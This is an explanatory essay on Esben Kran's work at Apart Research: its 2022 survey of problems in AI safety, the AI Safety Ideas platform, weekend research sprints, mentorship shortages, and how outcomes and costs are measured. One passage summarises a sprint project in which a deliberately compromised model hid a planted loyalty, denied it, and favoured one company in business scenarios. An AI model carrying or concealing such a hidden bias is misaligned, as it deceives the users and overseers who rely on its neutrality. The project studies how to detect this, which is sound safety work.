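# Esben Kran on growing the AI safety field: research sprints, open entry, measurement and funding

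## Esben Kran, Apart Research and the 2022 list of problems in AI safety

Esben Kran is a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded Apart Research in 2022. The non-profit runs weekend research events for people who want to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In forum posts and comments since then, Kran has argued that the field is hard to enter, short of supervision, slow to act, poorly measured and dependent on a few funders.

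In an undated biography from Apart Research, Kran describes co-founding a video game studio, then comparing 14 technologies to see where he could do the most good. He shortlisted AI safety but thought AI could too easily be used for harm, so he chose brain-computer interfaces instead. He studied cognitive science, worked as a data scientist and set up a brain-imaging lab at Aarhus University in Denmark. In 2022 he went to the San Francisco Bay Area to try the brain-computer interface industry. Talking with safety researchers there, and finding that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was writing more than 15% of his code, changed his mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive.

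Published profiles differ on his current role. The Foresight Institute's *Esben Kran* profile and the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Esben Kran* page both call him co-director of Apart, while the biography calls him its director. But the Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua* profile names Jaime Raldúa Veuthey as chief executive. A fundraising page from Seldon Labs, an accelerator for AI security companies, lists Kran as co-founder of both organisations and gives no current role for him at Apart. "Co-founder and former head" is probably the safest description, and the co-director titles probably date from an earlier arrangement.

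### Why a small field might stop growing

Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or productivity of people in a research field, as distinct from doing the research. Examples include teaching an introductory course and finding a supervisor for a student. The case for it in AI safety depends on whether the number of people in the field matters. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, says the outcome depends largely on "how many talented people are working seriously on making it go well".

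It is less obvious why the number stays low. Capable people may never find a way into the field, in which case more courses and open events would help. Or there may be too few experienced researchers, each of whom can guide only a few newcomers, in which case more applicants would just wait longer for guidance. A field can also run short of well-defined problems to give new people, or of money to keep them once they have trained. Effort spent on the wrong shortage is mostly wasted. In one of its first public projects, Apart tried to find out what was going wrong by asking people.

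### The pain points survey

In April 2022 Kran posted *Help us find pain points in AI safety* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good, and it supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. Apart Research wanted at least 40 interviews and 100 survey responses. It planned to keep a running list of the problems people raised, then publish a summary showing how many people had experienced each one, with possible solutions.

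The interviews were informal calls of about 30 minutes. After introductions and a minute on the person's age, occupation and background, the interviewer spent five to ten minutes asking about problems. Another ten to fifteen minutes went to repeated "why" questions, ranking the problems and thinking about solutions. At the end, the interviewer asked what the person liked about the community and requested referrals, including to people who had stayed outside it.

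Kran started with problems because the community already had plenty of project lists. The post links to more than ten of them and presents Apart's approach as new because it would identify what troubled people before proposing anything. Organisations could then see which AI safety projects would help most, which he thought was urgent because powerful AI might arrive soon. Apart did not strictly follow this order, since the same post mentions several ideas for safety-minded companies that the team had already worked on and an ideas platform it expected to launch soon.

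No public record shows whether Apart met either target. Neither the post nor its spreadsheet gives the number of interviews or responses, and Kran's EA Forum posts up to June 2024 do not include the promised summary. The post lists 37 problems and two good points, and the spreadsheet adds two more problems. The table below gives the entries most directly related to growing the field, with the spreadsheet's suggested remedies.

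| Problem | Complaint | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry is hard | The field looks closed, and a few institutions and groups dominate it | A platform where people can find project ideas; easy access to internships and volunteer projects |
| No clear step from learning to doing | People who finish an introductory course cannot tell whether to start a project, join a company such as Google or do something else | None |
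| Inaction while waiting for validation | People defer to leading figures and delay projects that they should simply start | More support for action and hiring in local groups; support for groups in Africa, India and South-East Asia |
| More criticism than celebration | People criticise a project before showing any excitement about it, and seldom praise one that goes well | Celebrations at EA conferences; rewards for solving the biggest problems; a dedicated celebrations group |
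| Outreach does not scale | Persuading people one at a time works, but reaches few | YouTube channels to point people to, such as Rob Miles's |
| Pessimism | Gloom about the chance of success drives people away | "Learn the criticism sandwich" |
| No meeting place | Researchers meet mostly in private online communities or at EA conferences | A conference for AI safety research |

Only ten of the spreadsheet's 39 distinct problems have a proposed remedy, and most of the remedies are about a line long. The shortage of supervisors and the difficulty of getting funding have none. Surprisingly, support for groups in Africa, India and South-East Asia is listed as a remedy for deference. The reasoning may have been that people far from the centre of the movement would be more willing to act without its approval, but this isn't stated in the spreadsheet.

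Growth is also a minority concern on the list. Nineteen of the post's 37 problems are about confusion within the research: unclear definitions, disagreement over what a solution would look like, and no sense of how far the field has come. A commenter who disclosed that they worked at Apart attributed much of this to the field being "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet share a basic framework, and suggested a more adventurous culture. Some of these problems still matter for recruitment. One entry describes how hard it is for an early-career machine learning researcher to choose a direction when senior people disagree about which directions are worth anything.

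I think most survey researchers would give the list little weight, mainly because of who answered. Apart recruited through the EA Forum and EA conferences in London and San Francisco, so it heard from people who were already close to the field and felt like complaining. When a reader who was still trying to enter the field asked whether the survey was meant for people like them, Kran replied that anyone could answer, which helps a little. But people who tried and gave up could best say whether entry is hard, and few of them would have been reading the EA Forum. The invitation also gave "I feel like AI safety is too pessimistic" as a sample answer, which may be partly why pessimism appears on the list.

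The list doesn't show how many people raised each problem, so a complaint shared by eighty people looks the same as a complaint from one. Readers could add entries directly to the spreadsheet, and these aren't distinguished from interview answers or the team's own observations. Some entries are also in tension, such as the complaint that core researchers disagree about the best approaches and the complaint that the theories of a single early organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dominate the field. The list is decent evidence that these complaints were circulating in 2022, but weak evidence of how common they were, and on its own it cannot establish what Kran believed.

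### Critique and deference in Kran's own words

Kran later dropped his doubts about some of the list's complaints. The clearest case is his comment on *The EA's guide to moral ambition*, a forum post comparing EA with the School for Moral Ambition, the historian Rutger Bregman's movement. "EA's critique culture has destroyed innovation in the field", Kran wrote, adding that criticism is often why a promising project does not exist or survives only in a weakened form. He also thought that newcomers to EA rarely find a community that is "action-oriented, innovative, and dynamic". He was repeating the list's complaints about inaction and lack of celebration, more strongly and as his own view.

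He named no project that criticism had stopped, partly because a project that nobody starts leaves little trace. His positive example was Copenhagen, where he said people had done well by making somewhat different bets from the rest of EA. He credited Danes with several organisations, including Apart and Seldon, both his own, and rated the group as more useful per dollar than most similar organisations. He presented this as personal opinion and gave no figures.

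The post Kran was answering defends criticism as part of the work, because people in EA ask for it to find out whether what they are doing is effective. One commenter argued that if some careers do a hundred times as much good as others, redirecting one person is worth as much as recruiting a hundred, which justifies some bluntness. Another suggested that people in EA scrutinise each other's projects because the projects share the same few funders, so people can see what else the money might have bought. If this is right, Kran may be addressing a symptom of how EA is funded, and a celebrations group would not do much to change the habit.

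Outside evidence on innovation only partly supports his claim. Nardo, another forum writer, also thinks that new ideas in AI safety have become scarce, but guesses that the peak came in spring 2022, exactly when Apart was collecting complaints about a culture of criticism. Such a culture could do slow damage, but if Nardo has the date right, it did not prevent the field's most inventive period. Nardo's possible explanations for the decline also include a simpler one, that ideas have become harder to find.

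### AI Safety Ideas

In October 2022, Apart released the platform that Kran had mentioned in April, announcing it in a post titled *AI Safety Ideas*. The website, four months in development, let anyone browse research ideas, add new ones and find something to work on. Apart had taken many of the first entries from public posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research.

Apart's argument addressed the missing step between learning and doing that the survey had identified. According to Apart, newcomers in 2022 had two main options, which were to take a part-time course ending in a small project or to move to London or Berkeley for about three months of full-time study and research. The second was closed to people who lacked the right visa, could not leave a job or degree, or had been rejected by the programmes. Apart wanted a third option, open research that took little time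 and that people could do from anywhere.

Apart planned to add features to the site over the following six months that would let users post hypotheses, attach positive or negative results to them, find collaborators and offer bounties. A funder could then pay for a specific result instead of backing a person or an institution. Later versions would give reviewed results permanent identifiers, like those of journal articles, and track progress across whole research agendas. Apart acknowledged that the site might attract too few users, or draw people into working on others' agendas at the expense of their own thinking. It also warned that inexperienced contributors might publish something that helped developers make AI more powerful without making it safer.

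The announcement had a friendly but modest reception, with 67 points and 13 comments on the EA Forum. Its copy on LessWrong, a related forum with a strong interest in AI, drew no comments. Several of the EA Forum comments were about practical matters. Three readers thought from the original title that the company OpenAI was behind the site, and Apart changed it.

The one substantial objection came from a self-described newcomer, who found the ideas on the site closely tied to the established picture of AI risk. Most seemed to assume that only human-level AI would be dangerous, and to focus on aligning one system with one user rather than on conflicts between groups of AI users. Someone with a different starting point might conclude that there was no room for them. Apart agreed that the platform had this bias and hoped it would broaden with time. But Apart also planned to choose administrators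 by their reputation score on the Alignment Forum and let them hide ideas by voting them down, which would have put the established community in charge of what newcomers saw.

Another forum author also saw the gap. *There should be an AI safety project board* argues for something similar, while noting that courses, exercises and supervised projects had already made the field much more accessible. Apart has published no usage figures, so it is hard to tell whether its site filled the gap. *Explore the AI Safety Ideas Platform*, an entry on EA's opportunities board, still advertised the site to volunteers in May 2026, but this doesn't show that anyone uses it.

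Other organisations have since built much of what Apart found missing. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, offered more than 130 mentored projects in spring 2026, and MATS, a full-time fellowship, now runs three times a year. Both select their participants, so neither is open in Apart's sense. The complaint about a few closed institutions now extends to AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2026) describes safety research moving out of universities and into these companies.

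Apart turned its attention from AI Safety Ideas to hackathons and similar contests quite early. Of the 19 posts on Kran's EA Forum page up to June 2024, eleven are about such contests and one is about AI Safety Ideas. The first contest post appeared a month before the platform launched.

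## The case for weekend research sprints open to anyone

Research sprints, the contests that replaced AI Safety Ideas, are weekend hackathons in which teams write a short pilot research report for a panel to judge. Apart called the early ones Alignment Jams. Like AI Safety Ideas, they are meant for people who cannot move or leave a job to join a full-time programme. They are also an alternative to selection by CV, which works badly for a physicist or software engineer with no safety credentials. A sprint lets that person take part from wherever they live and produce research they can be judged on. They also find out whether they like the work after only one weekend.

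Apart Research published the fullest version of this argument in November 2025, when it was already calling Kran its previous chief executive. It wrote that it put "meritocratic project work" ahead of credentials and deliberately courted experienced people from science and engineering, who could try a hackathon "without career disruption". Kran's own writing on sprints is more practical, and the best of it is advice to other organisers.

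### Kran's rules for a good weekend

Kran gave this advice in a comment on Yixiong's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, posted on LessWrong on 15 November 2024. Yixiong co-directs Georgia Tech's AI safety student group, which had run a safety track at the university's biggest AI hackathon. The track asked entrants to build tests of safety-relevant behaviour in language models. About 350 people came to the hackathon, and 16 teams submitted to the track. Yixiong considered six of the projects solid and the rest very noisy, since teams could enter as many tracks as they liked.

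Most of Yixiong's lessons are about getting people's attention. Participants choose a track by the end of the first day, dislike reading and ignore online announcements, so Yixiong recommends that organisers pitch in person at check-in and hold workshops before the hacking starts. Many people were unsure what they were supposed to do for the track. The main organisers never really understood the track either, and seemed to find it a chore. But a general hackathon reaches people who would never sign up for a safety event. A later post about the same group, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, reports that about half of those who submitted later took the group's introductory course or became engaged members. That is a high rate for one weekend, though the top two teams had won automatic places on the group's fellowship.

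Kran's first three rules deal with the confusion. Organisers should supply starter code that a participant can turn into a passable project by copying it and typing two commands, or by working through an online notebook. Small changes then make the project original. Kran had rarely, if ever, seen people hand in the starter code unchanged. Organisers should also provide a template that makes clear what to submit, because participants will spend most of the weekend in that document.

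The third rule is to get the judging criteria right, because participants use them to decide what to work on. Apart usually asked judges three questions:

- Does the project advance the topic of the sprint?
- Would it make the world safer if someone carried it through?
- Is the method sound, with code that others can check?

For people who arrive without a team, Kran recommended matching by idea rather than background. The best system Apart had found was to have people brainstorm before the event, share their ideas online and form teams around them. At a 2026 sprint site in Colombia, the organisers never published who was coming or what they wanted to build, so forming teams on the Friday was confusing, and one of the top participants dropped out partly because of this (Gelves, 2026, *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*).

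Kran also said a sprint should last at least two days, because one day is never enough for an original project. Apart's few one-day events had worked only for brainstorming. He had often seen teams with no working code and no good idea on Sunday morning go on to win. He attributed this to hours of trying ideas in code and throwing most of them away.

Kran also argued that a sprint should not run past the weekend. He said people who are free only at weekends stay away from longer events because they expect to lose to those who can work through the week. He also said people given three weeks will "actually spend much less time on it" than people given a weekend. He called this effect predictable but allowed that prizes could change it.

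This is an organiser's experience, not a controlled comparison. Kran gave no figures for hours worked, and the longer events he had in mind may have differed in topic, prizes and entrants. One may have been the Agency Foundations Challenge, which appears among Kran's forum posts and ran for just over two weeks in September 2023. Hours are also a poor measure of quality, since someone who thinks about a problem for three weeks and works on it for ten hours may do better than someone who works all weekend. The point about who can attend is easier to accept, although weekend events also exclude some people, such as those with weekend jobs or small children.

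Yixiong replied that the advice was "super valuable" and matched the group's experience, especially on starter materials and early submission requirements. Apart had helped with the Georgia Tech track, so the reply is more friendly agreement than an independent check.

### From a weekend to a paper

The sprint is the first of three stages. Under Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, an invited team has about two weeks to turn its sprint submission into a polished blog post or similar product to be considered for the second stage, the Studio. Selected participants spend four to six weeks there turning a project into a research proposal. Some then join the Fellowship, which supports them for four to six months while they work towards a publishable paper.

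One project that completed most of these steps was about AI judges. Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, but these judges are hard to calibrate and can be sensitive to the wording of their instructions. At a hackathon that Apart ran with the AI company Martian, a team began work on combining several judges, each with its own marking scheme, and training a system to weigh their scores to predict what people prefer. José and Fernando published a write-up, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, in July 2025, with much of it copied from the hackathon submission.

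According to a later funding request, *Interpretable Multi-LLM Judge System for Alignment Evaluation*, the team developed the research in the Apart Fellowship. By October 2025 it had become a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The paper kept the write-up's title. In it, Sprejer, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) compared the method with simple baselines, using simulated personas to represent people with different preferences. The July write-up looks like the blog post that Studio applicants have to produce, but there is no public confirmation that the team went through the Studio.

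Four of the paper's six authors were in Buenos Aires, São Paulo or Bogotá, far from the main centres of AI safety research. This is the kind of result the argument for sprints predicts. It is less clear that the sprint discovered unknown talent, because Sprejer also belonged to the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub and another author to a separate research group. The science was also at an early stage, and the funding request lists limited validation against human judgements among the project's risks.

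Most sprint participants never get this far. Apart describes the programme as having "a wide entry and a narrow exit", and by November 2025 it counted more than 5,000 sprint participants and 105 fellows. Apart describes letting people go after a sprint or the Studio as a feature. They leave with some research experience and something to show for it, while staff spend their time on the most promising projects. This disadvantages people who do good research slowly, since the first selection depends on what someone can finish in 48 hours.

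Kran wrote in a forum comment that an explicit goal for Apart's hackathon community server was to have little or no interaction between events, because people "should be out in the world doing direct work". Apart would invite some of them into its own lab, and others would carry on elsewhere. He wanted the server to maximise how much people did per hour of reading, rather than how long they stayed.

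Local organisers have mostly taken the opposite approach to Kran's. Gelves thinks most of a weekend's impact comes from what happens afterwards, and followed the Bogotá event with a picnic, one-to-one calls and daily opportunities in a WhatsApp group. Kran's approach makes sense where participants have a lab or a job to go to next. In a city with neither, people may just drift away when the server goes quiet.

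### Access outside the main hubs

Anyone can join a sprint online, and Apart also supports local sites where people work together in person. According to Apart Research's *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint*, that 2024 sprint had nine local sites, including Hanoi, Cape Town, Johannesburg and one in Kenya. The Global South AI Safety Hackathon in June 2026 had 17, across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific.

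Local sites are not always open to everyone. The Bogotá site had room for about 40 people, so Gelves asked applicants what problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and gave priority to those who already knew something about AI safety. AI Safety México's sites in Mérida and Guadalajara that same weekend were aimed at beginners.

| | Bogotá | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 179 applied, about 60 accepted | 106 registered |
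| Attendance | 33 on the first day | 65, including three online |
| Earlier AI safety publications | 2 of 13 survey respondents | None |
| Projects | 11 | 19 |
| Projects in the top 20% worldwide | 6 | 1 |

Selection probably explains much of the large gap. Gelves believes Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors available all weekend, but the Mexican organisers also describe having mentors, speakers and judges throughout. Gelves recommends the application question to other organisers because it "predicts submission quality better than credentials". That is close to Apart's own view, but Gelves gives no figures comparing the question with credentials. The Mexican sites still did what an open sprint is supposed to do, since Apart picked one of their projects, on AI regulation in a middle power, for its Fellowship.

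Kran also tried to improve access by connecting people who were already interested. On 22 March 2023 he posted the announcement of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). European researchers and organisers had founded it because the region's safety groups rarely interacted. ENAIS offered a member database, a map of groups and researchers, and a shared name for local events. It also planned to help independent researchers with practical problems such as funding and finding a legal employer. The founders focused on Europe partly because of the EU AI Act and partly because free movement makes events easier to organise. Volunteers ran the network at first, and the post advised anyone hoping for a paid position not to quit their job yet.

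The announcement scored 124 points, more than any other post on Kran's EA Forum page, but drew only three comments. All were welcoming, though one also complained that the sign-up form had lost ten minutes of the writer's work on a phone. ENAIS went on to run an AI policy course and recruit local course organisers. Kran later sat on its board, according to ENAIS's *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, and organisers in Latin America launched a similar network inspired by it. ENAIS made it easier for people to find each other, but a directory can do little about a shortage of supervisors.

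### The mentorship bottleneck

Apart's 2022 list of problems included too little feedback from top researchers and a shortage of supervisors that limits how many newcomers the field can take. For example, the Georgia Tech group's organisers could not find professors interested in AI safety, and SPAR, the remote mentoring programme they had helped build, quickly filled up with applicants.

Sprints seem to need less supervision than other ways of starting research. An organiser who hosted three of them at a London effective altruism hub called them a "perfect way" to offer technical material without much mentoring effort. One team's work was later cited on OpenAI's blog. With starter code and templates, newcomers have fewer questions for a mentor, and judges' comments give them at least some expert feedback.

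London may be an easy case, though, because people who come to an effective altruism hub have often read about AI safety already. Sprints probably need more mentoring in places with fewer mentors. In Mexico, many participants arrived expecting to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards research on the first day. At an earlier event, covered in *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective*, 76% of participants had never heard of AI safety, and they rated the mentors' help at 4.4 out of 5. Technical teams in Bogotá wanted more in-person help, but Colombia's strongest technical people mostly live abroad.

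The larger problem is the shortage of places after the weekend. In a November 2025 fundraising appeal, Apart said that it was operating at capacity and "cannot support the volume of qualified applicants" without more money. Apart had a reason to stress the shortage, but the details are plausible. It had about four full-time staff. It could take two or three times as many people at a hackathon for little extra money, but it would need another research project manager to accept more of them into the later stages. Expanding only the hackathons would leave more people waiting for those stages.

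Sprints ease the shortage of supervision at entry but move much of it to the Studio and Fellowship. They can still be worthwhile if they help mentors choose whom to supervise. A mentor who has read a sprint report knows more about its author than one who has read only a CV. But Apart has not published a comparison of sprint scores with later performance, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

Mentorship in AI safety is also debated independently of Kran. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), the founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research argued that the field already had between two and twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The founder agreed that mentorship was "a huge bottleneck", but thought that many fairly junior people would make good mentors if given the chance. Many experienced people had jobs at big labs and little reason to teach. One commenter,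 a machine learning engineer who had led a team and then spent a year and a half on independent safety research, described being rejected by many organisations. The post eventually led this person to a job, but more weekend projects would not have helped them much.

At MATS, at least, the limit seems to be the number of good mentors and the programme's capacity to host them, rather than the number of people willing to mentor. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by one of the programme's organisers, reports that applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for applications from would-be fellows. MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. Georgia Tech's organisers partly got round the shortage of good mentors by pairing faculty from outside the field with experienced student organisers, and had six projects running that summer.

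### Does fast growth lower quality?

Even with enough mentors, open entry could fill the field with weak researchers and make good work harder to find. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement around AI safety for roughly this reason. The MATS organiser replies that programmes and funders can filter at later stages, keeping their standards high however many people arrive, and that forums can moderate more strictly. The organiser adds that most talented people are still outside the field. Apart also relies on later filtering, since it lets anyone enter but advances only a few.

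A commenter with long experience of assessing grants replied that filtering gets harder as the crowd grows. People who see themselves as members of the field stay after being rejected. They learn to look good on whatever the selectors measure, and may press for lower standards, as the commenter thinks has happened at elite universities.

The two then argued about MATS itself. Its organiser pointed to rising coding scores and mentor ratings, and to an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic answered that heavier competition makes gaming likely, that the typical participant had become worse, and that half of participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. The organiser disagreed but accepted that many mentors now cared mainly about research skill and less about strategy. Acceptance rates can't settle much of this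 dispute because it is about what makes a good safety researcher.

Neither of them was discussing Kran or sprints, but the objection applies to sprints in a milder form. Kran noted that participants shape their projects around the judging criteria, which helps a well-designed event but also makes it easier to game. The rewards are modest. According to its Berlin listing, the January 2026 *AI Manipulation Hackathon* offered the top teams $2,000 in prizes, a possible route into the Fellowship and a guaranteed place at a workshop in Paris. However, someone turned away after a sprint has lost only a weekend, and has less reason for a grievance than someone who moved to another country for a fellowship.

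Newcomers to sprints might also publish something harmful, a risk Apart had acknowledged with AI Safety Ideas. Apart planned for this in an April 2026 sprint on AI and biosecurity. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewing submissions before release, restricting risky code and data, and rejecting proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures. These precautions add to experts' work. The organisers recruited more than 40 judges and expected just over 100 teams.

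### What a weekend project reveals in 2026

The case for judging people on their work depends on the work being theirs. AI coding agents make that less certain, because an entrant can now give them much of the programming and writing. The plan for the April sprint covers misuse in some detail but has no rule on AI assistance. Judges were to score novelty, impact, rigour and clarity of presentation, none of which depends on who or what wrote the code. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, supported the rehearsal on the first day in Mexico, so the organisers there evidently expected people to use such tools.

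A weekend contest in San Francisco tested the effect of AI help more directly. The organisers randomly assigned 37 teams to work with or without AI, according to The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted*. Three teams of each kind reached the final, and an AI-assisted team won. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so a repeat would probably favour the AI-assisted teams more.

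Entrants still differ in their choice of question and their judgement about the answer. In Apart's July 2026 sprint on secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases that make a model favour one company or government, a newcomer borrowed a method from investigations of disloyal employees. The resulting post, *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, describes questioning a deliberately compromised model, which denied having any loyalties. The newcomer then gave it identical business scenarios with only the company name changed, and its responses were gentler on one company. The idea is good, and coding help would not have supplied it automatically. But the post reports no test on an ordinary model, so some of the favouritism might have appeared without any planted loyalty. A judge can learn something about the author from both the idea and the missing test.

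Talking to participants is another way to find out what they understand. A mentor in Guadalajara was impressed that teams could explain in their final presentations where their solutions failed and what they had assumed. An AI agent can write a team's paragraph on limitations, but it is harder for the team to fake answers to a judge's questions in person. Remote entrants who submit only a report can't show their understanding this way, and they are often the people open sprints are meant to reach.

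## Measuring what field-building produces

A funder deciding whether to pay for more sprints needs to know what thousands of participants did afterwards. This is much harder to find out than what one team understands, which a judge can learn by asking questions. Kran already had views on how organisations should report this before Apart ran its first sprint.

### The /open proposal

In April 2022 Kran proposed on the EA Forum that every EA organisation publish its main measures of impact on a page at /open on its website. An organisation without data could post a short essay on its progress and why the work matters. His models included the charity evaluator GiveWell and the public grants database of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving.

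He was responding to *FTX/CEA—show us your numbers!*, a forum post asking FTX and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for the rough calculations behind their spending. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund was then backing EA projects, and CEA supports student groups. A member of CEA's groups team replied that it made too many small grants to publish calculations for all of them. The staff member said that firms such as McKinsey and Goldman Sachs spend about $1 million a year per university on recruitment, so similar spending on EA careers seemed worthwhile. Another reader asked why CEA wasn't comparing itself with other uses of EA money, such as GiveWell's charities. It's a good question, since the amount firms spend on recruitment is poor evidence of what CEA's spending on student groups achieves.

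Kran thought an /open page would answer common questions without taking up staff time, let outsiders criticise the measures an organisation used, and make staff decide what they were trying to achieve. He also discussed the likely objections.

The most familiar objection is that organisations would work to improve the number instead of their impact. Kran answered that they should choose measures that represent the impact well, and recommended a business book on how to do it. His answer mostly restates the problem, because AI safety has no agreed measure that does this. For long-term work with no immediate results, he suggested counting citations or hypotheses tested, with an essay as the fallback.

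Organisations might also display only their best figures. Kran hoped dashboards would attract enough scrutiny to prevent this, and thought them less prone to motivated reasoning than the update posts organisations write to justify their funding. But he expected organisations to show the public different measures from the ones they track internally, to give a better quick overview. That undercuts one of his main reasons for the page, since outsiders would be criticising figures that nobody uses to make decisions.

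He was more convincing on lost time and dangerous information. He argued that tracking goals helps staff focus, and that outside evaluators work faster when records already exist. An organisation that thinks publication is risky shouldn't publish, but it can usually share productivity figures safely. Apart Research later did something similar in its 2023 request for hackathon funding, which disclosed two major cases of unsafe projects without describing either.

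The proposal drew only five comments. One commenter asked whether Kran had spoken to any organisations, and suspected that the tools would not solve a problem those organisations had. Kran replied that he had not talked to any major organisations about /open. That same month, he argued in the pain points post for finding out what troubled people before proposing anything. The omission matters less because donors and outsiders would probably benefit more from these pages than the organisations filling them in would.

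### Apart's published totals

Apart Research has published many figures, but mostly in funding appeals, the format Kran trusted less. The fullest set is in its November 2025 appeal, written by Jaime Raldúa Veuthey rather than Kran. The table compares that set with figures from the 2023 request, a mid-2025 appeal by Apart, and the early 2026 totals Apart gave on the events site Meetup.

| | 2023 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | Early 2026 |
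|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900+ | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 6,000+ |
| Sprints | 13 | 42 | 45 | 55 |
| Research reports | 168 | Not given | 485 | Not given |
| Fellows | Not given | 105 | 105 | Not given |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Not given | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Placements | Not given | 26 | 30 | Not given |

Some of these totals are probably out of date. The number of papers stays at 22, although the November appeal reports a paper accepted at the main NeurIPS conference since June. The appeal also lists five hackathons since June, but the total rises by only three. These look more like clerical errors than exaggeration, and the paper count is probably too low. Cumulative totals also make it hard to check whether targets were met. In an earlier funding request, Apart Research planned for 30 fellows in spring 2024, but the later figure of 105 isn't broken down by year.

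By November 2025 Apart had about one report for every ten participants, down from one for every five in 2023. Part of the fall may be due to timing, because the participant total seems to include more than 1,000 people at an event that same weekend who had not yet handed anything in. Without them, the ratio is about one report for every eight participants.

Even so, most participants probably never submitted a report. According to Gelves, 25 people in Bogotá produced 11 reports. If teams elsewhere were about that size, Apart's 485 reports had roughly 1,100 authors, or 22% of its participants. Apart doesn't explain whether a participant is someone who signed up, attended or submitted, or whether a person who enters three sprints counts once or three times.

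It may also be getting easier to raise the number of reports. The Global South hackathon in June 2026 had 216 submissions, nearly half as many as Apart had collected in its first three years. The event was large, but coding agents probably helped too.

Thirty placements among 5,000 participants is 0.6 per hundred. That is a poor measure of the programme, because Apart expects most people to leave after a weekend. About 1,500 of the 5,000 also joined after the mid-2025 count and have had little time to find a job. Dividing by the 105 fellows instead gives 29 per hundred, but some people placed may never have been fellows.

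The placement figure is probably too low as well. Apart admits that it kept limited data on people at local sites, and organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech have told it about several career changes. In 2023 a funder urged Apart to track participants' careers. Kran replied that Apart had lacked the capacity to follow everyone, so "it's not comprehensive data at all". CEA had given a similar reason for not publishing its calculations. Kran's 2022 proposal had treated tracking nothing as a more serious failing than being too new to have results, and although Apart was tracking something, it was not tracking the outcome that mattered most to its case.

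### The 2025 Impact Report

Apart Research's *Impact Report V1.0* accompanied its mid-2025 fundraising campaign. In a reply to a donor on Apart's behalf, Kran wrote that the team had since refined and rerun parts of its "impact evaluation pipeline". As results, he listed organisations that had cited Apart's research, employers that had hired its participants, and programmes that had accepted them.

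Kran did not explain what qualifies a job as a placement in the pipeline, or how much of the credit belongs to Apart. He listed jobs separately from places on programmes such as MATS, and it is unclear whether the total of 30 includes both. The employers range from Anthropic and Google DeepMind to AIforAnimals, so not every placement is a job in technical AI safety.

Kran's list of citing organisations has nearly 60 entries and looks like the output of automatic matching, since Meta appears under three names and Alibaba under two. It also includes the Space Telescope Science Institute and the games company Ubisoft. Citations are good evidence that other researchers noticed a paper, but weaker evidence that it changed anyone's work, because researchers also cite papers in passing or to disagree with them. A citation from a team that builds safety tests would be more informative than one from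 Ubisoft, but the list doesn't include the number of citations or the reasons for them.

### What a participant costs

According to the November appeal, about $12,500 pays for a hackathon with more than 300 people, or roughly $42 each. About $1,000 supports a Studio participant and $5,000 a fellow. Apart's first 45 hackathons averaged about 111 participants, and a hackathon of that size would cost $112 per person on the same budget. The mid-2025 appeal gave a figure in between, $200 for three people, or about $67 each.

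Gelves spent about $3,430, most of it from Apart, on a local site in Bogotá, or $104 per person attending and $310 per finished report. These figures exclude the prizes, judging and online platform that Apart provided centrally. They also exclude the organiser's unpaid nights and weekends, which Gelves considered the main constraint, ahead of money and talent.

Dividing Apart's whole income by its placements gives roughly $65,000 per placement. Apart raised about $680,000 in the year before its mid-2025 appeal, and its 26 placements over two and a half years average about ten a year. This estimate is probably too high, because it assigns no value to the research and applies a recent year's income to earlier years, when income was lower. Dividing the $42 cost per participant by the rate of 0.6 placements per hundred participants gives $7,000, which is far too low because it leaves out the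 Studio, the Fellowship and most of the staff. Neither figure includes the free computing that partners provided, worth more than $5,000 per fellow.

Apart's quoted cost per paper is at least consistent with the other figures. It said in mid-2025 that $100,000 would produce four papers, or $25,000 each. It had about five fellows for every published paper, so at $5,000 per fellow, a paper would also cost about $25,000.

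### What the surveys measured

The 2023 funding request reports an "8.7/10 net promoter score" and a 9.15% rise in participants' own estimates of their chance of an AI safety career. It gives no sample size or response rate. In a forum comment, Kran mentioned surveys of attitudes before and after an Alignment Jam and offered to share the anonymized results privately. The career figure may come from these surveys, but he did not say so.

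A net promoter score is usually the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend something, minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. It runs from −100 to 100, so 8.7 is probably the average answer. Groups with the same average can have different net promoter scores. If 70% of people answer 9 and the rest answer 8, the average is 8.7 and the net promoter score is 70. If 74% answer 10 and a lukewarm 26% answer 5, the average is still 8.7 but the score is 48.

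The career figure is also ambiguous. Someone who starts with a 20% chance of entering the field would finish at about 29% if the rise is in percentage points, but at about 22% if it is relative. Kran's write-up of Apart's first event in 2022, *Results from the language model hackathon*, reported a larger average rise of 12.5%, but only 15 people submitted projects. In a group that small, one person going from 10% to 90% would raise the average by more than five points.

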